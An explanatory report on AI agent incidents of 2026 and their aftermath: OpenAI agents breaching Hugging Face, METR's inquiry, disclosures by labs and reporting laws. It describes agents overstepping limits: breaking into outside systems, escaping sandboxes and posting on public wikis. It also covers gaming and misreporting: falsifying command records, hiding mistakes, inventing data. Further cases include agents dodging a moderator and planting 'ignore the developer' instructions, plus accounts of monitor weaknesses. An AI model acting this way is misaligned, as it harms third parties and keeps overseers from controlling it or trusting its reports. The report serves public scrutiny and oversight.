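The plan in the technical report covers containment, alignment, monitoring and incident response. For containment, OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in separate virtual computers behind two independent layers of network controls, so that a single failure should not let an agent out. Other changes address the models' motive for cheating. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI is therefore training models to stop safely, or ask for clarification, when a task seems impossible.

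Automated monitors must now read the written reasoning in all training and testing where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitors for the investigation using what it had learned about this incident. They should perform well on behaviour that OpenAI already knows to look for, but may do worse on new behaviour.

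The most useful repair may be OpenAI's new rule that responders should pause the activity when a severe alert comes in, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff now need a reason to let tests continue, whereas on 27 June the staff on call let them run because they saw no need to stop them. OpenAI is also working on a way to shut tests down automatically if nobody answers an alert. However, the rule applies only to alerts that OpenAI itself classes as severe, so it would have changed nothing in June if OpenAI had classed that alert as routine.

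OpenAI is also writing down which teams must respond to an incident, who may stop a model and who must approve restarting it. The plan is vaguer about informing victims. OpenAI will notify affected parties "where appropriate", the same words Anthropic used about its espionage case. In July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials, but the plan sets no deadline for notifying victims of future incidents.

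## The outside investigation at OpenAI and the evaluators now inside the labs

The main outside account of the July breach came from three researchers whom OpenAI let onto its premises while its own investigation continued. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests whether frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. Ryan Greenblatt, who works for the AI safety research group Redwood Research, joined them on contract.

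### Six days at OpenAI

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. The next day, METR agreed to a much smaller investigation at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR expected a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and thought a narrower one might give the public basic facts sooner. OpenAI offered two days, then invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all.

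| What METR had proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour | No access to the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, all from OpenAI |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
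| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | None, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |

OpenAI set the period covered as 26 June to 13 July, although virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. Six resembled questions on METR's own list. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. That question was fair, since an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the test's targets are impossible to break into in the intended way, but it was also the one most likely to spread the blame beyond OpenAI.

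METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave the investigators free access to its models, which they valued at about $400,000. They used this access for the inquiry, so it was hardly a gift, but it gave OpenAI control over how fast they could work. At their request, the company raised their limit in stages from 40 million to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) per minute.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a description of the inquiry's general scope and terms. It limited quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments.

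### Checking that the evidence was complete

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they needed a way to check whether the company had given them everything relevant. The agents had left messages on a shared board, and OpenAI had supplied a copy of it. The investigators picked messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. If the transcripts were complete, they should have found nearly all the writers.

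In early August the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Of 15 sampled messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three to a writer. OpenAI repeated the check with a bigger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30 percent of the activity. It then assembled a much larger set of transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and another six to a likely author. They concluded that they now had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

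The larger set changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified some of the records of their own commands, which happened in at least 96 transcripts. They had searched for deception on an earlier visit and missed this. If the inquiry had ended after the original two days, the public would have received an incomplete account and had no way to know how much was missing.

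OpenAI deserves credit for this, but it supplied most of the data the investigators wanted only after both sides had measured how much was missing. On 3 August the investigators had proposed a wider set of data and offered to continue without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI chose that option because collecting the data would take substantial time. Other investigators could use the same sampling method wherever a company selects the evidence, provided they have a second set of records to compare it with.

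### What the inquiry established and what it left out

OpenAI had already described the message board and the agents' break-in to its own systems in its August conference talk, reported in Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had first reported that its agents wanted to steal the test's answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that most seem to have been looking for information about how the test was scored. No agent tried to warn a human, and the investigators' search found only three to six that considered it.

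OpenAI published its own report on the same day. That report drew partly on the inquiry, so the two do not independently confirm each other, and it is hard to tell which facts the company would have released anyway. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report and had no mandate to check it.

They also had no mandate to examine what happened before 26 June, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, or the company's safeguards, investigation and repairs. The public depends largely on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* for information about these. The investigators still heard some evidence about the earlier period from several OpenAI researchers, who said the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

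Another weakness was that the three investigators could not themselves read a thousand transcripts, which often ran to millions of tokens each. They relied on AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the attackers. These assistants produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. One assistant overlooked a large amount of data behind a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as harmless diagnostics, and Sol's summary did not make clear that the label was deceptive.

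The investigators saw no sign that Sol lied to them, but could not rule it out. Their positive findings are fairly safe because someone can inspect the quoted messages and falsified records. Their negative findings are weaker. For example, their finding that agents rarely thought about hiding from humans depends on Sol having noticed and reported the cases where they did. Two easy checks would be to have another company's model do a second reading and to have people read a random sample in full.

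METR needs good relations with the companies it studies, and the three investigators worried that a harsh report would discourage labs from inviting anyone in again. Wijk and colleagues write that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. Readers can't tell which judgement calls they mean. The figures probably weren't affected much, but the concern may have influenced what the report emphasised and which points the investigators argued with OpenAI about. Both are much harder for outsiders to check.

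### The criticism from Congress

On 10 August, Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, and 28 colleagues wrote to OpenAI to request the incident logs and answers to 23 questions. OpenAI replied three weeks later but did not release the logs. It directed the members to material already public, including its conference talk and METR's report. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) called this insufficient and wrote that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release".

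He had a point about the substitution. METR had agreed to seven questions about what the agents did. Casar and his colleagues had also asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its own safety framework, how often its models had left their permitted environments over the past year, and whether it had told any government agency. METR's report would not contain those answers, because OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave such matters out.

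On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote, citing the New York Times, that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data from only a single week. The official period was two and a half weeks, but a single week fairly describes the transcripts. He also quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while", and he asked for a list of those incidents.

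Both politicians made the findings, which were already alarming, sound more sinister than they were. Casar wrote that agents had faked records "to avoid detection", and Blumenthal wrote that they had planned to sacrifice themselves as decoys. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents that discussed changing their records wanted to fool the program that scored the test, not people. The "sacrifice" was to risk failing their own task so that other agents could learn how the scoring worked. The investigators published so much detail that anyone can check the politicians' accounts against theirs.

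Online critics objected more simply that a report isn't independent if the company it covers can edit it and decide whether to invite its writers back. That would be obvious in most industries. Air accident investigators, for instance, don't need an airline's permission to see its records.

The arrangement can be defended on the grounds that, as far as the public record shows, it worked better than anything the authorities had tried. Members of Congress asked for logs and received links, while three researchers with no legal powers read agents' unedited reasoning and got more data when they pointed out gaps. Congress may not be the best comparison, though. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union (Fortune (2026)). A letter from individual members of Congress also has no legal force, so OpenAI's refusal is weak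 evidence of what a subpoena would produce. Voluntary access quickly gave the public a good description of the agents' behaviour, but it was never likely to produce a judgement on OpenAI's management, since OpenAI could decline to discuss the subject. Blumenthal has a bill that would make independent audits compulsory.

The investigators learned the agents' goals mainly from the agents' written reasoning, and the next inquiry may have less of it to examine. Blumenthal notes that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, as "less monitorable", and that safety researchers had warned that technical changes in the model could make similar investigations harder. Even an investigator with full legal powers would have this difficulty if the records no longer showed how a model reached its decisions.

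### What researchers found without permission

Nine days after the two reports, independent researchers called the Nightingale collective published a discovery that neither report had covered. AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had been using DSEWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming website, as a message board. The agents posted 18,000 messages under 3,700 different names over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). They exchanged test answers and suggestions for escaping their restricted environment. Blumenthal's letter gives the figure as "nearly 20,000 posts" and cites the researchers' own website, so he seems to have rounded their number up.

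The collective could reconstruct what happened because a wiki keeps a public record of its edits. Willison summarises their timeline. Agents left test edits on another wiki on 11 May and reached DSEWiki on 24 May. On 2 June a human moderator noticed what looked like spam and started cleaning it up. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they saw the moderator deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

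The moderator was therefore one of the first people to see OpenAI's agents misbehaving, but had no way of knowing it, because automated posts on an old website look like ordinary spam. OpenAI could have recognised the posts as its agents' work, and may have done so. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down on 22 June, and Blumenthal writes that the researchers suspect the company knew by then. If they are right, OpenAI knew about the wiki two months before its August report. But the agents may instead have stopped suddenly because a round of testing had ended.

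The official inquiry had little chance of finding any of this, because the period it covered began four days after the main activity on the wiki ended. The burst in early July fell within that period, but nearly all the investigators' transcripts came from later, and their questions concerned the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said it chose 26 June as the start date because that was when a model first gained administrator access to an internal service. That date was sensible for a study of the break-in, but it happened to exclude weeks of public misbehaviour that outsiders had not yet noticed.

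Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers searching for traces, which soon turned up on sites well beyond the German wiki. Reuters lists some of these sites: a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up for a high school course, the personal websites of two Polish tech workers, and a hobbyist site about text editors. None of the owners answered Reuters. OpenAI had not publicly explained how or why its agents used the sites.

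The obvious weakness in the volunteers' evidence is that anyone can post on a public wiki and claim to be an OpenAI agent. Fortune (2026) says only that OpenAI "seemingly" built the agents behind the further sites. The case that the German wiki posts are genuine is stronger, because a hoax would have required thousands of posts over several weeks, and because OpenAI's own researchers had told METR about improvised message boards dating from May. Only OpenAI's records could show which model was responsible and who at the company knew.

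### Evaluators with a desk inside the lab

For years, labs have let outsiders test models before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, usually by giving a team an early version of a model and letting the team apply its own methods. These testers learn what a model can do, but not how the company uses it internally. In early 2026, METR went further with a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning.

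After the summer's incidents, both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to this in September, and in October Anthropic announced that METR had started (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

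In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The main terms compare as follows:

| | Breach inquiry at OpenAI (July–August) | METR at Anthropic (from October) | Four assessors at OpenAI (from November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven questions about 18 days | Models, safety practices, incidents and risk management | A separate agreed scope for each assessor |
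| Publication | After OpenAI's redactions and comments | Anthropic has no veto | Independent, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Any non-public information except general scope and terms | Narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information |

On paper, METR's position is strongest at Anthropic, where it can tell the public that Anthropic removed something and whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. The breach investigators, by contrast, had to find wording for redactions that OpenAI would accept.

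The first results are less encouraging. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier, so the assessment may have had separate terms. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that the details could help other AI developers move faster.

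Anthropic has a good reason for withholding evidence. If AI is accelerating research at one lab, publishing exactly how would help its competitors and might increase the danger that the assessment was about. METR published a table of which kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about ambiguous evidence they can't see. A second evaluator with the same access could read the evidence separately and publish whether it agreed, without revealing anything to competitors.

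### Who can send the evaluators away

Both companies own the systems and let the evaluators in voluntarily. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) objects mainly that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify people with such ties.

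Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic gave up any veto over publication. That concession weakens the claim that METR can't be a check at all. An evaluator who can publish has some power even without legal authority, since a lab that ended the evaluator's access after a critical report would attract attention. The risk of bad publicity is less of a deterrent to gradual pressure. A lab could answer questions late or narrow the next agreement, and METR would have to decide each time whether it was worth complaining.

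Amodei's comparison with banking fails on the same point. Banks do have outside examiners working in their offices, but the examiners work for a regulator, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't remove them. A modest law could bring the labs closer to the banks' position without creating a large new agency. It could require a lab that ends or restricts an evaluator's access to report the decision and its reasons to a public authority, and let the evaluator file a reply. An authority with security clearance could also read the redacted parts, which the public can't.

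The scarcity of qualified people may be harder to fix. METR took part in the breach inquiry and now works inside both companies. Few organisations could replace it if it fell out with the labs, and a systematic mistake in its work could affect what the public believes about both. OpenAI's use of four assessors is better in this respect, provided their scopes overlap enough for one to notice what another has missed.

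### Protecting researchers nobody invited

The researchers who found the German wiki took little legal risk, because they read pages that anyone could open. Testing a lab's models without permission is riskier. Terms of use often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so a researcher who tries may lose their account. United States computer crime law is also not always clear about when such testing becomes unauthorised access.

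In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to use that law to charge people for good-faith security research. This helps, but the department can change the policy, and companies can still sue. The policy also concerns security flaws, so someone testing whether a chatbot flatters users or gives dangerous advice to a suicidal teenager might not qualify, although the ChatGPT cases suggest that such research matters just as much.

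Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that labs promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts for testing. Such a promise is quicker to obtain than a law, but the lab can withdraw it, and researchers would need it most when they had found something embarrassing to the lab.

A lab can't know people's intentions, so it could judge their conduct afterward and protect those who reported the flaw promptly, took no more data than they needed to prove it, and gave the company time to fix it before publishing. The usual worry is that criminals will claim to be researchers, but a thief who copied customer records would not meet these conditions.

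Owners of websites that agents have used may need protection too. Their visitor logs contain internet addresses that could help confirm where the agents came from, but the owners may hesitate to give the logs to volunteers because of privacy law. A clear legal way to share these logs would have helped the researchers with their hardest problem, proving whose agents they had found.

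## Other agent incidents of 2026: when victims, governments and the public were told

Most computer systems keep no public record like the German wiki's, so their owners have to notice an intruding agent themselves, which they may well fail to do, or wait for the lab to tell them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into three organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

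OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each disclosed further incidents in September and October, after very different delays:

| | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Three companies (Google) | Visa applications (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 June | May, day unknown | One in May, 19 in August, days unknown |
| Discovery by the lab | August, day unknown | Unknown | Late September |
| Notice to the victim | 10 September | Unknown | 8 October |
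| Publication | 24 September, by the Australian government | 18 September | 9 October |
| Event to discovery | 6–11 weeks | Unknown | 4–5 months for the first, 3–9 weeks for the rest |
| Discovery to notice | About a month | Unknown | 1–2½ weeks |
| Notice to publication | 14 days | Unknown | 1 day |

### Australia's Medicare statistics portal

The statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, offers data that anyone may download. In June an OpenAI model researching healthcare costs got into parts of the portal that the government says were not public. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI and the government both say there is no evidence that the model reached patients' records. OpenAI says the model reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese,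 says it also wrote files to an internal server, which OpenAI's published account did not confirm.

OpenAI discovered the access to the Medicare portal in August, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* reports that OpenAI notified Services Australia, which is responsible for the portal, on 10 September. OpenAI sent the notice to a general public email address, where a breach warning could easily be missed among routine enquiries.

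The Australian government announced the incident two weeks later (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Albanese called it a hack and ordered a forensic investigation. He also questioned the delay and told Sam Altman of his "extreme concern" (Open Magazine, *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data*, 2026).

On 28 September OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026), the company named four agencies whose sites its models had accessed and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk. Within days it disclosed another case, involving the national parks service of New South Wales. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised again to a parliamentary committee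 on 6 October and promised to notify anyone else affected "promptly and directly" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026, citing the Guardian).

Kwon's promise deals with the most easily avoided part of the delay. OpenAI had also taken at least six weeks to discover what its model had done, and a better way of contacting victims would not shorten that.

### Google and the three companies

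In May, Google's Gemini got into the protected systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test run by the firm Irregular. Irregular had invented a company for the model to attack but mistakenly gave it a name that matched a real internet domain. Some of the test environments also had unintended internet access, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

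Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said that Google had made sure the three companies knew, but did not say when they were told. In *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Fischer and Presta (2026) write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public. The test took place about four months before Google's statement, so they are presumably counting from when Google learned of the intrusions, which would be late July.

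If so, Google had a good example to follow. After OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July. It found three incidents the next day, notified the organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. Anthropic urged other labs to carry out similar reviews. Irregular had also been involved in Anthropic's tests. By September Google was one of the few labs that had not disclosed a security lapse, as Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

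Google says in its defence that Gemini stopped once it identified the systems as belonging to real companies, and that it did no damage. Those are decent reasons to treat the incident as minor, but they are Google's own assessment. Google has not named the three companies, so journalists can't ask them whether they agree.

### Visa applications and a false police tip

Anthropic disclosed, without a journalist asking, that its models had submitted 20 applications for temporary US visas through the State Department's public website during testing. Cross (2026) writes in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the applications were incomplete and that the agents filed them after practice environments failed to load. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the department had not processed any of the applications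 and that an official said the agents had not hacked its systems.

Anthropic reported the incident itself, but it told the government far more than it told the public. The day after telling the department, it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed that some cases involved government websites but named no agency. The public learned the number of visa applications from the State Department official, who spoke to Axios.

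The same document describes a false tip about an unsolved murder. On 18 July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen webpages. It came across a Philadelphia police form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but had not thought to forbid submitting forms (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026)). The tip ended up as spam and never reached investigators.

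Anthropic then turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A new White House task force on AI told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It said this was "not optional" but named no penalty.

### Why companies wait, and what waiting costs

OpenAI delayed telling Australia because it wanted to finish its internal investigation, and it has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. First accounts are often wrong or incomplete. Anthropic's quick review in July missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light only in August. But the July warnings were no less useful to the organisations that received them, so a lab can tell a victim what it knows on the first day and correct it later.

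Anthropic gives security as a reason for not naming the affected organisations, since a name could point other intruders to a weakness, and adds that the organisations asked not to be named. That justifies keeping details from the public for a while, but not from the victim, who has to know about a weakness to repair it.

Uncertainty is a stronger reason for not disclosing an incident, since a lab may not know whether its model broke a rule or whether the result matters to anyone. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, pointed out that the industry has no shared framework with explicit standards for disclosure. Labs also can't warn website owners about every odd visit. But a model reaching a government's non-public files is clearly serious enough to disclose.

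In Australia, the delay deprived the government of evidence and time. It began its forensic investigation about three months after the event, and organisations often delete old server logs. If Services Australia had known in August, it could have closed whatever gap the model had found and looked for the disputed files while more evidence remained.

The Philadelphia tip did no known harm, but Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police calling the delay "unacceptable" and saying that homicide cases "involve real victims, grieving families". If the tip had looked more convincing, detectives might have spent weeks on it and a family might have heard about a new witness, and only Anthropic could have told them that the witness didn't exist.

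### OpenAI's six incidents and its deadlines

On 16 September, six days after writing to Services Australia, OpenAI disclosed six other incidents, the earliest from the previous October. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe them:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions into its own summaries of its work, including directions to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
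- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to hide mistakes and invented missing historical data.
- A model looked for credentials that nobody had given it, and made up earnings figures when it could not obtain the real ones.
- Models twice uploaded material to public websites without asking the user.
- Models in separate training exercises exchanged answers through an internal software repository.
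- Agents working together put a workbook on public websites to share it, although their instructions were to use only local files.

Most of the incidents on the list would probably never have become public without it, because they left few traces outside OpenAI. The list omitted the Medicare access, although OpenAI already knew about it. Australians learned of it eight days later from their government.

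OpenAI also announced voluntary deadlines. It will publish incidents within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer, and OpenAI expects most complex cases involving third parties to need one. It may issue an early notice in such cases, but security, legal and other obligations can delay the details.

These deadlines are short, and they are better than having none. But they are firmest for incidents that stayed inside OpenAI, where nobody else is waiting for a warning. A case like the Medicare one would probably count as a larger investigation. The deadlines are also for publication, whereas a victim first needs a private message. A separate deadline of two or three days for telling the victim would be easy to add, and Anthropic did so in three days in July.

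Six business days is a demanding target if OpenAI counts from when an employee first flags a case. But if it counts from when reviewers declare the case ready, it can take as long as it likes beforehand and still meet the deadline.

### Counting the incidents

Ten days after OpenAI's announcement, the number of known problems seemed to jump from a handful to tens of thousands. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating that many episodes in which models did something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Unnamed sources provided the figure and said it could grow much larger. Altman admitted that OpenAI's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". The company paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

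The total is less alarming than it sounds because it includes failed attempts and tests in which staff deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. Most of the episodes are not known to have harmed anyone. Labs also run an enormous number of tests. Anthropic reported that its model Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs in experiments where escaping was the only way to complete the task. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

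The number of incidents Anthropic found depended on which transcripts it searched. The company reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it first searched about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. It found a fourth while preparing material for METR, in transcripts it had overlooked. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

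Later that month Anthropic discovered the visa applications. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, since Anthropic considers the applications much less severe than the four intrusions. The total is four if it includes only the intrusions, and 25 if it also includes each visa application and the police tip. Neither total includes an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of another Claude model. Google does not regard the three Gemini intrusions as misalignment, so they would count as unauthorised access but not as misalignment incidents.

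Using Claude to look for misconduct by Claude raises the same doubt as using GPT-5.6 Sol in the inquiry at OpenAI. Some records are also unavailable. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that the company had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems in hundreds of millions of transcripts. He could not say whether customers had used Claude on those systems, citing a policy of not retaining their data.

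All this makes it risky to compare labs by the number of incidents they disclose. A lab that searches hard and defines incidents broadly will look worse than one that barely searches. Labs should publish how many transcripts they searched, how they chose them and what they counted as an incident, much of which Anthropic did in September. An outside evaluator could then rerun part of the search with a different model.

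### Employees as a separate source

OpenAI's new procedure lets any employee flag a suspected incident, and an employee who wants to disclose a case but is overruled can take it to senior leadership. This helps when a middle manager blocks disclosure. It would not have helped much with the earlier warnings about monitoring, because two employees had already emailed them to top executives. Staff whose company doesn't act on their concerns can still talk to reporters, as some Microsoft employees did about the company's Israeli military customer.

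On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether future models should stay inside the companies.

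OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. The Hugging Face breach supports Anthropic's point about internal models. Both replies concern what the companies may do next, and outsiders still cannot judge how badly the tests went.

Anonymous employees' accounts are weak evidence for details. Readers can't tell how many employees "many" refers to, or whether the people who spoke to Axios worked on the tests or only heard about them from others. Worried staff also have more reason than their colleagues to call a reporter. In September, some people at OpenAI had told Axios that they saw the Hugging Face breach as a one-off and expected later disclosures to be less severe.

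Employees are still valuable because they can tell outsiders that something exists, which is the information outsiders most often lack. An official who has never heard of an internal model can't ask for its test results. Once staff have mentioned it, the official or an embedded evaluator can ask for specific logs and dates, and the company has to produce them or refuse openly.

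## What the reporting laws required in these incidents

When agents escaped their test environments in 2026, the labs mostly decided for themselves whom to tell and when. California and the European Union already had incident reporting laws, but the Hugging Face breach, the best documented of these cases, probably fell outside California's reporting requirement and may have fallen outside the EU's.

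### California's SB 53

Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
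- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

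The breach injured nobody, which rules out the first and third categories, and the known damage was far below the second category's $1 billion threshold. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the fourth category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, and that the test, which measured hacking ability, was arguably not designed to elicit deception. They expected that category's last element to be the hardest to satisfy, because an incident with limited costs and no injuries is far from mass casualties.

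The case for a report became stronger in August, when Wijk and colleagues described agents that had falsified records of their own commands. But the falsification seems to have been aimed at fooling the program that scored the test, and a court might or might not find that this subverts a developer's "monitoring". On catastrophic risk, the state could argue that the law lists unsupervised cyberattacks and loss of control as ways a catastrophe could happen, and that OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated both.

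California's officials did not make that argument. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The hearing took place 16 days before the public learned about the falsified records. The office later told the site that the law was never meant to cover all security incidents at AI companies. That answer would be fair for a leaked password, but not for this breach, which the company's own models carried out.

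A report would have added little anyway. SB 53 gives a lab 15 days from discovery to file, so OpenAI, which connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, would have had until 4 August. It disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. The report has to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Because the 15 days start at discovery, a lab that takes months to notice an incident can still meet the deadline. SB 53 also doesn't require anyone to tell the victim, and the main failure in the Medicare case was that the victim wasn't told.

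The law's definition of a frontier model leaves another gap. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving models trained with less, but does not require it, however capable the model or serious the harm.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders can't check by requesting the reports, because they are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary starting on 1 January 2027, but the definition is so narrow that there may be very few reports to include.

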